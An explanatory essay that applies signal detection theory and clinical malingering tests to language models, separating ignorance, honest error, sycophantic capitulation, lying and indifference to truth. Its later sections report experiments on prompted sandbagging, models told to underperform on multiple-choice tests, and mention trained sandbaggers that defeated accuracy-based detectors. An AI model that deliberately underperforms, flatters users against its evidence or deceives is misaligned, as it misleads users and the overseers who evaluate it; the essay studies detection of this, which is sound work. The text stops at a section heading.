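# Telling language models that misreport the truth from models that never track it

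## What is the difference between misreporting the truth and not tracking it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which small piece of text is likely to come next, picking one and adding it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and they answer factual questions well enough that many people use them as reference works. They also state falsehoods, usually in the same fluent tone as everything else. Researchers mostly call these falsehoods hallucinations, a word that covers errors with quite different causes. Sometimes the model doesn't represent the truth internally at all, and sometimes it does but still gives an answer that departs from it. Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because people's answers depend both on what they can tell apart and on what they are inclined to say. Their methods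 for separating the two are an obvious thing to try on models.

Suppose that a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "Sydney". At least four histories could lie behind that word:

- The model never learned the fact. Sydney is a famous Australian city, so "Sydney" is a plausible thing to write.
- The model learned a falsehood. Everything inside it points to Sydney, and the answer passes that on faithfully.
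- Something inside the model registers Canberra, but the user has already insisted on Sydney, and the model gives the answer that suits the user.
- Something inside the model registers Canberra, but this plays no part in producing the answer. "Sydney" comes out for some unrelated reason.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel case in which a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same output for three reasons. It may lack the information and write something plausible. It may have mixed evidence and side with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing a goal that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The example also separates two kinds of user-pleasing history, a trained habit of agreeing and a goal that the falsehood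 advances.

Experiments have found behaviour that fits these stories. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then had a simulated user push one specific wrong answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small model from Meta, gave in on 300 of 313 questions. When asked again, it got 267 of those 300 right in a fresh conversation but only 24 in the same conversation. The follow-up questions differed in wording, so a smaller comparison of 46 cases that kept the final question the same is more trustworthy. In that comparison, the model was right 42 times after a neutral history and 16 times after the full argument. In most cases, the model still had the fact after giving the false answer, but Dutta and colleagues warn that such behaviour does not by itself identify anything inside the model.

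A model can get a question wrong after answering it correctly before, even when the prompt doesn't push it toward a wrong answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model got right on all six attempts, then changed the prompt. One new prompt only asked for factual, precise answers and gave one worked example, yet the three models still got between 4% and 12% of those questions wrong. One model had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but named the Arctic fox under the new prompt. It is hard to tell from this mistake whether the new wording weakened whatever in the model registered the polar bear as the answer, or only reduced its influence on the output.

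### Two links

That ambiguity is easier to handle with a simple picture, in which the truth affects the model's internal evidence and the internal evidence affects the report:

truth → internal evidence → report

Internal evidence is anything inside the model that bears on whether a statement is true. The report is the answer the user receives, along with any stated confidence. A signal tracks the truth when it differs systematically between true and false statements, or between right and wrong answers. A model misreports when its report departs from its internal evidence for any reason, including flattery, lying and malfunction.

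The model that never learned about Canberra lacks the link from truth to evidence. The model that learned a falsehood has wrong evidence on this point, and its report follows that evidence. The user-pleasing model has accurate evidence, but the user's wishes override it in the report. In the last history, the link from evidence to report is missing.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, measures only the two links together. Take questions with two possible answers. Let $a$ be the chance that the internal evidence favours the right answer and $b$ the chance that the report follows the evidence, and assume that the two are independent. The report is right when both links hold, and also when both fail:

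$$\text{accuracy} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A model with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.7$ usually registers the truth but often misreports it, and it scores 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. A model with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$ registers the truth less often and misreports less often, and it also scores 0.66. So does a model with $a = 0.66$ and $b = 1$, which never misreports anything.

Testing the two links separately requires an estimate of the model's internal evidence. To get one, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask about the same fact in a neutral setting and in one that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. They treat the neutral answer as the model's belief. Comparing that belief with the truth tests the first link, and comparing it with the answer given under pressure tests the second. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs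 (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60), so one link can strengthen while the other weakens. Ren and colleagues attribute the honesty scores largely to design decisions and later training, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that computing power itself makes models less honest.

Marking answers only as right or wrong also ignores how much confidence the model expressed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that such marking cannot distinguish a confident error from one expressed with suitable uncertainty.

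### Lying, honest error, carelessness and indifference

An honest error is a false statement that the speaker's own evidence supports. The model that learned the wrong capital makes one.

Lying has further requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, yet his statement was true, and the $(1-a)(1-b)$ term counts such cases.

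Whether a machine can intend to deceive is contested, but requiring intent affects which answers are scored as deception. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts a wrong answer as deception only if there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. It also excludes falsehoods that the model produces on instruction and openly labels as incorrect.

Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, a philosophical essay first published in 1986, argued that lying requires attention to the truth. A liar must think he knows what is true in order to replace it with a falsehood, and an effective lie has to fit the surrounding facts. The bullshitter picks his claims to suit his purpose, and as for the authority of the truth, he "pays no attention to it at all." Frankfurt's example is a remark by Fania Pascal, who told Wittgenstein after a tonsil operation that she felt like a run-over dog. He answered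 with disgust that she had no idea how such a dog feels. Frankfurt reads this as a complaint that she was not even trying to describe her feeling accurately.

On this account, bullshit can be true. A model whose answers don't depend on its internal evidence is still indifferent when it happens to be right, for example when it names Canberra as Australia's capital, so no single answer can expose it. If a speaker lies consistently on two-option questions, a listener can recover everything the speaker registers by flipping each answer, but this recovers nothing from an indifferent speaker. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this contrast by scoring indifference according to how weakly a model's claims depend on its internal belief.

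Carelessness lies between honest error and indifference. A careless speaker tries to get things right but gives the evidence less attention than the claim requires. An indifferent speaker doesn't care whether the evidence supports the claim. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) uses "careless speech" more broadly, for any speech that lacks appropriate care for truth, including confident oversimplifications and misleading references.

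The argument that language models are indifferent to truth rests mostly on how developers train them. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing, much of it accurate and some of it fiction, jokes or error. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which DeVilling (2025) describes in three stages in *The Polite Liar*. They train the model further on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. DeVilling argues that the people comparing answers favour confident, complete ones over admissions of ignorance, so the process rewards the impression of reliability. On this view, the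 result is structural indifference, not deception. Wachter and colleagues go further and call a model's true answers an accident of probability and human feedback.

A model's answers may still depend on its internal evidence even if its training target ignores truth. A student who cares only about marks will still use what she knows whenever right answers earn marks. In the experiments of Simhi and colleagues, models kept at least three quarters of their reliably right answers under every altered prompt, including one that began with false answers to other questions. That would be surprising if their internal evidence never affected their answers. Experiments would have to measure how strong this dependence is and how training changes it.

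### Where to measure a language model

A model's answer is the easiest thing to collect. Its stated confidence, also called verbal confidence, is the next easiest: the user asks how sure the model is, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100. The model produces that number as text, in the same way as the answer, so the number is part of the report too.

Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, typically a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3 (the figures are invented). The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A user may therefore see "Sydney" even though the model gave "Canberra" a higher probability. Researchers usually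 work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

A token's probability is the probability of a particular wording, not quite the probability that a claim is true. "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" split the probability between them, though both give the same answer. Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by making the question multiple choice and reading the probability of the response's first token. The probabilities can also differ from the confidence a sentence expresses. DeVilling imagines a model that has 60% internal confidence in the date of the steam engine but writes without qualification that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712.

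The deepest level is the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its probabilities. The model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of these numbers, often thousands of them, which the next layer transforms. People can't interpret the activations by looking at them, but researchers can record them for many statements of known truth and train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort the true from the false. With classifiers of this sort, Simhi and colleagues separated correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge at rates well above chance. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the fourth Sydney history, a probe could read Canberra from the activations, but the model did not use that information in its answer.

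Anyone can read a chatbot's answers, but outsiders can see token probabilities only if the company provides them. Reading activations requires the model's files, which most leading commercial developers keep private.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The two faults need different fixes. Simhi and colleagues tried a simple one, adding an instruction to be entirely factual whatever problems the text might contain. It fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, depending on the model and the prompt, but about 3% at most where the model lacked the answer. A model that lacks the answer needs better knowledge, from more training or an outside source, and failing that, it needs to admit that it does not know.

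When the strongest models get a fact wrong, the cause may more often be failed recall than missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the Wikipedia passage where the fact appears, cut off just before the answer. They then asked about the same fact in ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third. Letting such models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and far fewer of those they had not stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

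These lost facts fit the two-link picture a little awkwardly. A fact may be stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, without showing in its probabilities or activations for a particular question. The model can then look ignorant under one wording of the question but not under another. Anyone judging what a model registers therefore has to state the conditions under which it was tested.

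A faulty readout is a different problem, in which the model's internal evidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, but the model claims 95% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. The step from evidence to report needs repair. Recalibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match the actual rate of being right, can repair it without teaching the model new facts.

Neither more knowledge nor different training rewards would address deception. A liar in Frankfurt's sense works from the truth, so more knowledge would, if anything, make for better lies. Shi and colleagues expect changes in training rewards to affect a trained habit of agreement, but they expect a model that selects falsehoods to advance a goal to need a change in the goal itself, along with limits on how much it can work out about its own situation. They also think a model's training data limit how far misleading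 habits can go, while strategic deception can go as far as the model's capabilities allow.

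## What can a pattern of right and wrong answers reveal?

To choose between those repairs, we need to diagnose the problem, and the easiest evidence to collect is the model's own answers. We can learn very little from a single answer but more from a few thousand, because a model that leans toward one response makes different mistakes from a model that can't tell true from false. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy, imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a defendant is guilty.

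### Evidence and a criterion

Suppose a reporter, human or machine, reads statements one at a time and calls each one true or false. The theory assumes that each statement produces some evidence for its truth inside the reporter, and it represents the amount of evidence as a single number. True statements tend to produce higher numbers than false ones, but the two sets of numbers overlap because some false statements sound convincing and some true ones sound odd. In the simplest version of the theory, both sets follow bell-shaped normal distributions with the same spread, or standard deviation.

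Because of the overlap, no cutoff sorts the statements perfectly. The reporter must still adopt one, its criterion, and call a statement true whenever the evidence exceeds it. In psychology, the hit rate $H$ is the share of true statements that the reporter calls true, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of false statements that it calls true.

Lowering the criterion raises both rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because the radiologists were using different criteria. The profession's remedy was to have each radiologist check all the images with a lax criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

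Two formulas separate the reporter's evidence from its criterion. Both use the function $z$, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.841) \approx 1$ and $z(0.159) \approx -1$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

To see why they work, suppose the evidence averages 0 for false statements and $d'$ for true ones, with everything measured in standard deviations. If the criterion is at $x$, then $z(F) = -x$ and $z(H) = d' - x$. Subtracting $z(F)$ from $z(H)$ leaves $d'$, the distance between the two averages. This is the reporter's sensitivity, and it is zero if the evidence doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Adding $z(F)$ and $z(H)$ and multiplying by $-1/2$ gives $c = x - d'/2$, which is how far the criterion is above the midpoint between the two averages. The reporter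 leans toward "true" if $c$ is negative and toward "false" if it is positive.

### Five reporters

Five invented reporters show what these measures can separate. Each judges the same 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements.

| Reporter | Calls true, of 1,000 true | Calls true, of 1,000 false | Accuracy | d′ of its answers | c | d′ of its internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 841 | 159 | 84% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
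| Yes-biased | 994 | 691 | 65% | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Inverting liar | 159 | 841 | 16% | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Indifferent | 841 | 841 | 50% | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 841 | 841 | 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The candid reporter puts its criterion midway between the two averages. The yes-biased reporter has equally good evidence but sets its criterion 1.5 standard deviations lower, so it accepts almost every true statement and most of the false ones. Its accuracy is 19 points lower, which would suggest that it knows less, but the two reporters' d′ values are the same to within rounding. If training had pushed a model toward agreeing with whatever it reads, its answers might show this pattern.

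The inverting liar works out what the candid reporter would answer and gives the opposite. Its d′ is −2, as far from zero as the candid reporter's. Stanislaw and Todorov, who have cooperative volunteers in mind, attribute negative values to sampling error or "response confusion", meaning that a person says yes when intending to say no. With 2,000 statements, sampling error can't produce a d′ of −2, but a reporter that had mixed up the labels would produce the same counts as the liar. A negative d′ therefore shows that the answers carry information about the truth with the sign reversed, but not why.

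The indifferent reporter has the same internal evidence as the candid one but doesn't use it, and calls about 84% of all statements true whether or not they are. The ignorant reporter also calls about 84% of statements true, but it has no internal evidence. Their counts are identical, so every measure computed from the counts is identical too, and testing them on another million statements wouldn't help tell them apart. When d′ is computed from answers alone, it measures how well the reports distinguish true statements from false ones. A d′ of zero could mean that the model has no evidence about the truth or that its reports don't use the evidence it has.

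Researchers can also plot $H$ against $F$ for every possible criterion, from one so strict that the reporter calls nothing true to one so lax that it calls everything true. The points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The candid and yes-biased reporters are at different points on the same curve. The indifferent and ignorant reporters share a point on the diagonal, where $H = F$, and the liar is below the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement produces more evidence than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a reporter with no evidence and about 0.92 when d′ is 2.

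Tracing the curve requires hit and false-alarm rates at more than one criterion. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe shifting the criterion by changing the payoffs for hits and false alarms, which makes people stricter or laxer. Graded answers such as confidence ratings can serve the same purpose. The full curve is worth tracing because d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal with equal standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly suspect, and a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't test it. If it fails, two reporters with the same evidence and different criteria can get different values of d′, but the area under the full curve doesn't depend on the assumption.

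### A second measurement

The simplest way to tell the indifferent reporter from the ignorant one is to ask again under neutral conditions, as Ren and colleagues did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers under that instruction and readily gave the right ones under control instructions.

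Changing the form of the question can also reveal evidence that a report leaves out. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes a nineteenth-century experiment in which two psychologists tested themselves by comparing slightly different pressures on a finger. Even when they reported feeling no difference, they picked the stronger pressure well over half the time if they had to choose. Their reports depended on what they counted as feeling a difference, a criterion the forced choice didn't require.

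A second question helps only if the reporter uses its evidence when answering it. A reporter that is indifferent to the truth in every setting will always look ignorant, however neutral the wording, so the researcher has to look at token probabilities or activations instead.

### Doing worse than a guesser

An inverting liar can be detected because it gets more answers wrong than it would by guessing. Clinicians have used the same principle since the 1970s to detect people who fake, or malinger, an impairment. *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* traces their method, symptom validity testing, to the forced-choice tasks of psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. It was first used on people who claimed to be deaf. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, explains how it works on a suspect who claims not to remember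 a crime. The examiner writes a series of questions about the crime scene, each with one right and one wrong answer that sound equally plausible. Someone with real amnesia has to guess and should get about half of them right. Someone who reliably gets fewer than half right must be recognising at least some of the right answers to avoid them.

How low is low enough? Take 100 two-choice questions. The number that a pure guesser gets right follows the binomial distribution, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of 35 or fewer right answers is

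$$P(X \le 35) = \sum_{r=0}^{35} \binom{100}{r}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.002$$

so about one guesser in 570 would do that badly. Scores on shorter tests stray much further from the average by luck, and so the cutoff has to depend on the length of the test. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, calculated the probabilities for tests with 2 to 10 options and up to 100 trials.

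The chance that someone with real amnesia would score badly differs from the chance that someone who scores badly has real amnesia, which also depends on how common feigning is and how often feigners score that low. Jelicic confuses the two in the case of Randy, who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and claimed to remember none of it. Randy got 14 of 20 questions wrong. A guesser would get at least that many wrong slightly less than 6% of the time, and Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. Suppose that half of all such claims are genuine and that half of feigners do this badly. About 6 of every 100 genuine claimants and 50 of every 100 feigners would then get a score like Randy's, so the chance of real amnesia would be about 10%. The case against him also rested on other evidence, including a score of 32 on a questionnaire about implausible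 symptoms, where 17 is enough to suggest feigning.

The 50% baseline in Randy's test holds only if ignorance doesn't favor either option, a condition that is also important when testing language models. If the right answers tend to sound unlikely, an honest person with no memory of the crime will score below 50% too. Jelicic's test began with 25 questions, and a panel of ten forensic psychologists who didn't know the facts picked the more plausible answer to each. Their choices showed that the options in five questions weren't equally plausible, so those questions were removed.

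### Lying half the time

A score below chance is strong evidence of knowledge, but a score at chance is poor evidence of ignorance. Suppose that a person knows a fraction $k$ of the answers, deliberately gets a fraction $\lambda$ of those wrong, and guesses the rest. On two-choice questions the expected score is

$$k(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = \tfrac{1}{2} + k\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda\right)$$

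Accuracy on two-choice questions falls below one half only if the rate of lying, $\lambda$, is more than one half. Someone who knows all 100 answers and lies on 50 of them scores 50, which doesn't reveal the lying. If that person decides each lie by tossing a coin, the scores follow the same distribution as a guesser's. Lying on 30 of the 100 gives a score of 70, which an honest person who knows only some of the answers could also get.

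*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports from earlier laboratory studies that about 40% of feigners mainly choose wrong answers, while 45–50% mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. Forced choice tests detect 40–60% of feigners and clear about 95% of genuine performers.

Below-chance scores can be much rarer in clinics. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, examined 470 patients on two forced-choice memory tests and found nobody below chance on either. All 40 patients with dementia scored above chance, because the tests are so easy that even people with severe memory loss can do them. Erdodi concludes that a below-chance cutoff passes most of the people whose results are invalid. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*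 (2025) still describes scores below chance as the best determinant of malingering. Both can be right, because a below-chance score can be nearly conclusive evidence and still be very rare. Giving several tests helps somewhat. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, studied 1,032 people examined for legal cases. They found that several tests were more likely than one to turn up a below-chance score, and that sections that seemed harder turned up more of them.

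The order of right and wrong answers can help expose someone who scores at chance on purpose. Orthey and colleagues had 73 students feign red-green colour blindness by mixing right and wrong answers, and compared them with simulated guessers. Each student had to pick the green square from a red and a green one 100 times. In the standard version of the task, the number of right answers barely distinguished feigners from guessers (AUROC 0.53). Counting how often the answers switched between right and wrong did better (0.69), because people who try to look random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In another version, the researchers made the colours fainter on some trials, which makes the task look harder but doesn't affect someone who can't tell the colours apart. Some students let the apparent difficulty influence their answers, and a test for that influence caught 27.8%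 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of guessers. These patterns come from human misconceptions about randomness and colour blindness, and a language model needn't share them. The strongest evidence that the students could tell the colours apart came at the end, when the researchers asked them to answer 20 trials honestly and nobody made a mistake.

The kind of error can also carry information that the overall score leaves out. Schindler, Kissler and colleagues (2013), in *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, showed people 20 faces and then asked them to pick these out from among 20 new ones. Eleven people claiming compensation, whom another test had marked as probable malingerers, did about as badly as 13 patients with dementia. On average, the suspected malingerers missed 9.1 of the old faces and wrongly accepted 4.0 of the new ones, while the dementia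 patients missed 4.7 and wrongly accepted 6.9. These averages give a d′ of about 1.0 for the suspected malingerers and 1.1 for the patients, and a $c$ of about +0.4 and −0.2 respectively.

So the suspected malingerers leaned toward "new" and the patients toward "old". Schindler and colleagues think that people who feign memory loss imagine that nothing looks familiar, whereas too much looks familiar to many real patients. The groups are small, and the test used to sort them misses many malingerers. Still, $c$ is the more informative of the two numbers here, although people who use signal detection theory ordinarily treat it as a nuisance to remove.

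### Telling language models to fail

A language model that hides its abilities on a safety test poses much the same problem as a patient who hides an intact memory. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether the clinical rule would catch such a model. The three models tested, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, were small and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, for 24,000 answers in all. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level multiple-choice test with ten options per question, so random guessing would get 10% right.

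One set of instructions asked for ordinary answers. Another told the model to underperform, as if it were a much weaker model. A third added pressure by warning that answers would be closely checked for errors, but didn't ask the model to fail. The fourth asked for different kinds of wrong or weak answers, and one version told the model to pick the option least likely to be correct. Cacioli decided in advance that the clinical approach would count as promising if accuracy under the instruction to underperform fell significantly below 10% in at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

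It did so in none of them. The lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction. Qwen gave the same answer as before to between 62% and 88% of questions, depending on the subject, and its law score rose from 30.0% to 30.6%. For these two models, the experiment mainly tested whether they would follow the instruction and barely tested the reasoning behind below-chance scoring.

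Llama's accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points in each subject when it was told to do badly, but this seems to be largely because it favoured certain letters. With options labelled A to J, it chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%, whereas its ordinary answers were spread almost evenly. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 points. A model that recognised right answers and avoided them would have done worse on those questions.

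Telling Qwen and Phi to pick the least likely answer had a very different effect from telling them to "deliberately underperform". Qwen's accuracy in economics dropped to 2.4%, from 54.6% under ordinary instructions, and Phi's dropped to 3.0% in psychology and economics. Cacioli takes this as proof that both models can recognise a right answer and avoid it, and that "deliberately underperform" doesn't trigger that ability. The first claim is a little strong, because a model choosing among ten options can score near zero by spotting one absurd option each time, without any idea which of the other nine is correct. Knowing that one option is wrong identifies the right answer only when there are two choices. The low scores do show that the models' evidence tracks the truth, but the ordinary scores show how often they could find the right answer. Each of the low-accuracy scores also rests on only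 about 167 questions, and just four of the eight pass the strict threshold that Cacioli set for the main test. Qwen's 12.0% in law isn't below chance. Llama stayed above 10% in every subject, so it either couldn't invert its answers in this format or didn't follow the request.

Using ten options also makes the clinical rule much harder to trigger. With $m$ options, a model that knows some answers and avoids a fraction $\lambda$ of them falls below chance only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1 - 1/m$. This threshold is 50% for two options and 90% for ten, so a model that avoided three quarters of the answers it knew would still have scored above chance here. The result of 0 out of 12 therefore rules out near-total avoidance in these models, but other evidence is needed to test for partial avoidance.

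### Moving the answers around

For Llama, that other evidence was the preference for E and F. But the benchmark lists its options in a fixed order, so the options at E and F may just have happened to be attractive wrong answers. Option order was already known to affect language models' answers. Cacioli cites one study in which reordering the options changed models' scores by 13% to 75% or more, and another that traced much of the effect to a built-in preference for particular option letters.

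Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, reran the ordinary and underperforming conditions on the same 2,000 questions, once with the options in their original order and once with them rotated rather than fully shuffled. The rotation shifted every option along by the same random number of places, wrapping those at the end around to the start. Llama's choices should have moved with the options if it was drawn to particular wrong answers, and stayed at E if it was drawn to that position.

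Overall, the distribution of answers across positions changed little when the options were rotated. Llama, instructed to underperform, chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, and its shares for F and G also barely moved. After rotation, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% across all questions under ordinary instructions. Without the instruction to underperform, rotation changed every model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

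The results for individual questions were less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance that the main test would require more than half of the answers to keep their letter after rotation, but only 37.3% did. Another 19.7% followed the content to its new letter and 43.0% did neither, so the result was ambiguous. Most of the remaining answers moved among E, F and G. The preference seems to describe Llama's answers as a group without determining its answer to any one question.

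The 72.1% also shows that Llama's answers still depended partly on the content of the questions. Llama chose E about 50% of the time overall, so if content had had no effect, it would have been right about 50% of the time when E was correct. It also chose F and G more often when they were correct than it did overall (33.3% against 17.5% for F, and 34.0% against 12.8% for G). In signal detection terms, the instruction gave Llama a strong bias toward a few letters but left some positive sensitivity to the truth. Answer avoidance would have made Llama choose each of these letters less often when it was correct.

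When instructed to underperform, Llama scored 21.7% with the options in their original order. A model that knew 31% of the answers, guessed the rest and deliberately avoided about half of what it knew would get the same two scores, 38.0% and 21.7%. Only the breakdown by position, not overall accuracy, distinguishes that model from Llama.

The 4.3% at position A shows how the clinical rule can mislead. It is well below the 10% expected from guessing, but the model scored that low because it favoured other letters, not because it avoided right answers. If a test had happened to put most of its right answers at A, Llama would have scored below chance and appeared to be lying knowingly. So would a completely ignorant model with the same letter preferences. Below-chance scores on multiple-choice questions point to knowledge only if the right answers are spread across the positions so that a model's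 letter preferences can't raise or lower its score.

Cacioli suggests using the letter preference as a detector. It needs no access to the model's internals and measures how evenly the answers spread across the letters, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Llama's score fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to underperform, while Qwen, which ignored the instruction, stayed at about 0.97. But this drop comes from one model and one very explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often other high-pressure prompts would lower the score of a model that wasn't hiding anything. The preference also varied between experiments. In the first, Llama chose E for 32% of the same questions rather than 51%, and Phi's earlier preference for J did not return.

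A more capable model would probably underperform less clumsily. If it chose wrong answers for their content, a test for below-chance scores could detect this, but only if the model answered wrongly more often than it would by guessing. Cacioli describes adversarial trials from 2025 in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to catch them. The models imitated the scores of weaker models well enough to defeat the methods that relied on accuracy.

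## How can confidence be scored against accuracy?

If a reporter also rates its confidence in each answer, researchers can use those ratings as well as its accuracy. The ratings may reflect evidence that the answers left out. Psychologists call the original task the type-1 task, which might be judging whether a statement is true. The type-2 task is to judge whether one's own answer was right. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) treats the two tasks as if an actor answered and a rater graded the actor, although both are the same person.

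### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It has metacognitive sensitivity if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A reporter's confidence can have either property without the other.

Machine-learning researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group, $f_j$, with the share of its answers that are right, $\bar c_j$. If group $j$ holds $N_j$ of the $N$ answers, then

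$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\bigl|f_j - \bar c_j\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every group. The result depends somewhat on the grouping, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one group can cancel out.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Fleming and Lau show how to split it into parts, where $\bar c$ is overall accuracy:

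$$\text{Brier} = \bar c\,(1-\bar c) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - \bar c_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (\bar c_j - \bar c)^2$$

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second is a calibration error like the ECE, but with squared gaps. The third, resolution, is larger when accuracy differs more between confidence levels. It lowers the score because it reflects an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

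Suppose two reporters each get 60% of their answers right. The first gives 60% confidence to every answer. This reporter is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but no one could use the confidence ratings to tell which answers are right. Dayan compares such a person to a weather forecaster who announces the average yearly chance of rain every day. The second reporter, an example from Fleming and Lau, gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her ECE is 0.38, which is very poor, but anyone who knew how she used the scale could tell exactly which of her answers were right.

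The Brier score slightly favours the first reporter, 0.24 to 0.262, even though only the second reporter's confidence is informative. By the formula, the second reporter's resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24, so spreading out her ratings would improve only her calibration, although Fleming and Lau suggest it would raise her resolution. Relabelling her 90% as 100% and her 80% as 0% would reduce her Brier score to zero, but no relabelling could make the first reporter's confidence informative.

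Calibration also requires that ratings be probabilities. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues asked 181 people two-option questions and told them that 0% confidence meant a guess, although a guess is right half the time. The researchers had planned to measure bias by subtracting accuracy from confidence, but dropped the plan because it wasn't clear what 0% meant to the participants. Sensitivity is easier to measure on such a scale because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

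People's overall confidence can also vary for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, had 473 people judge which of two countries had more inhabitants and which of two boxes held more dots. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but no less accurate. Measuring how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones therefore requires a method that ignores its overall level.

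### The type-2 curve

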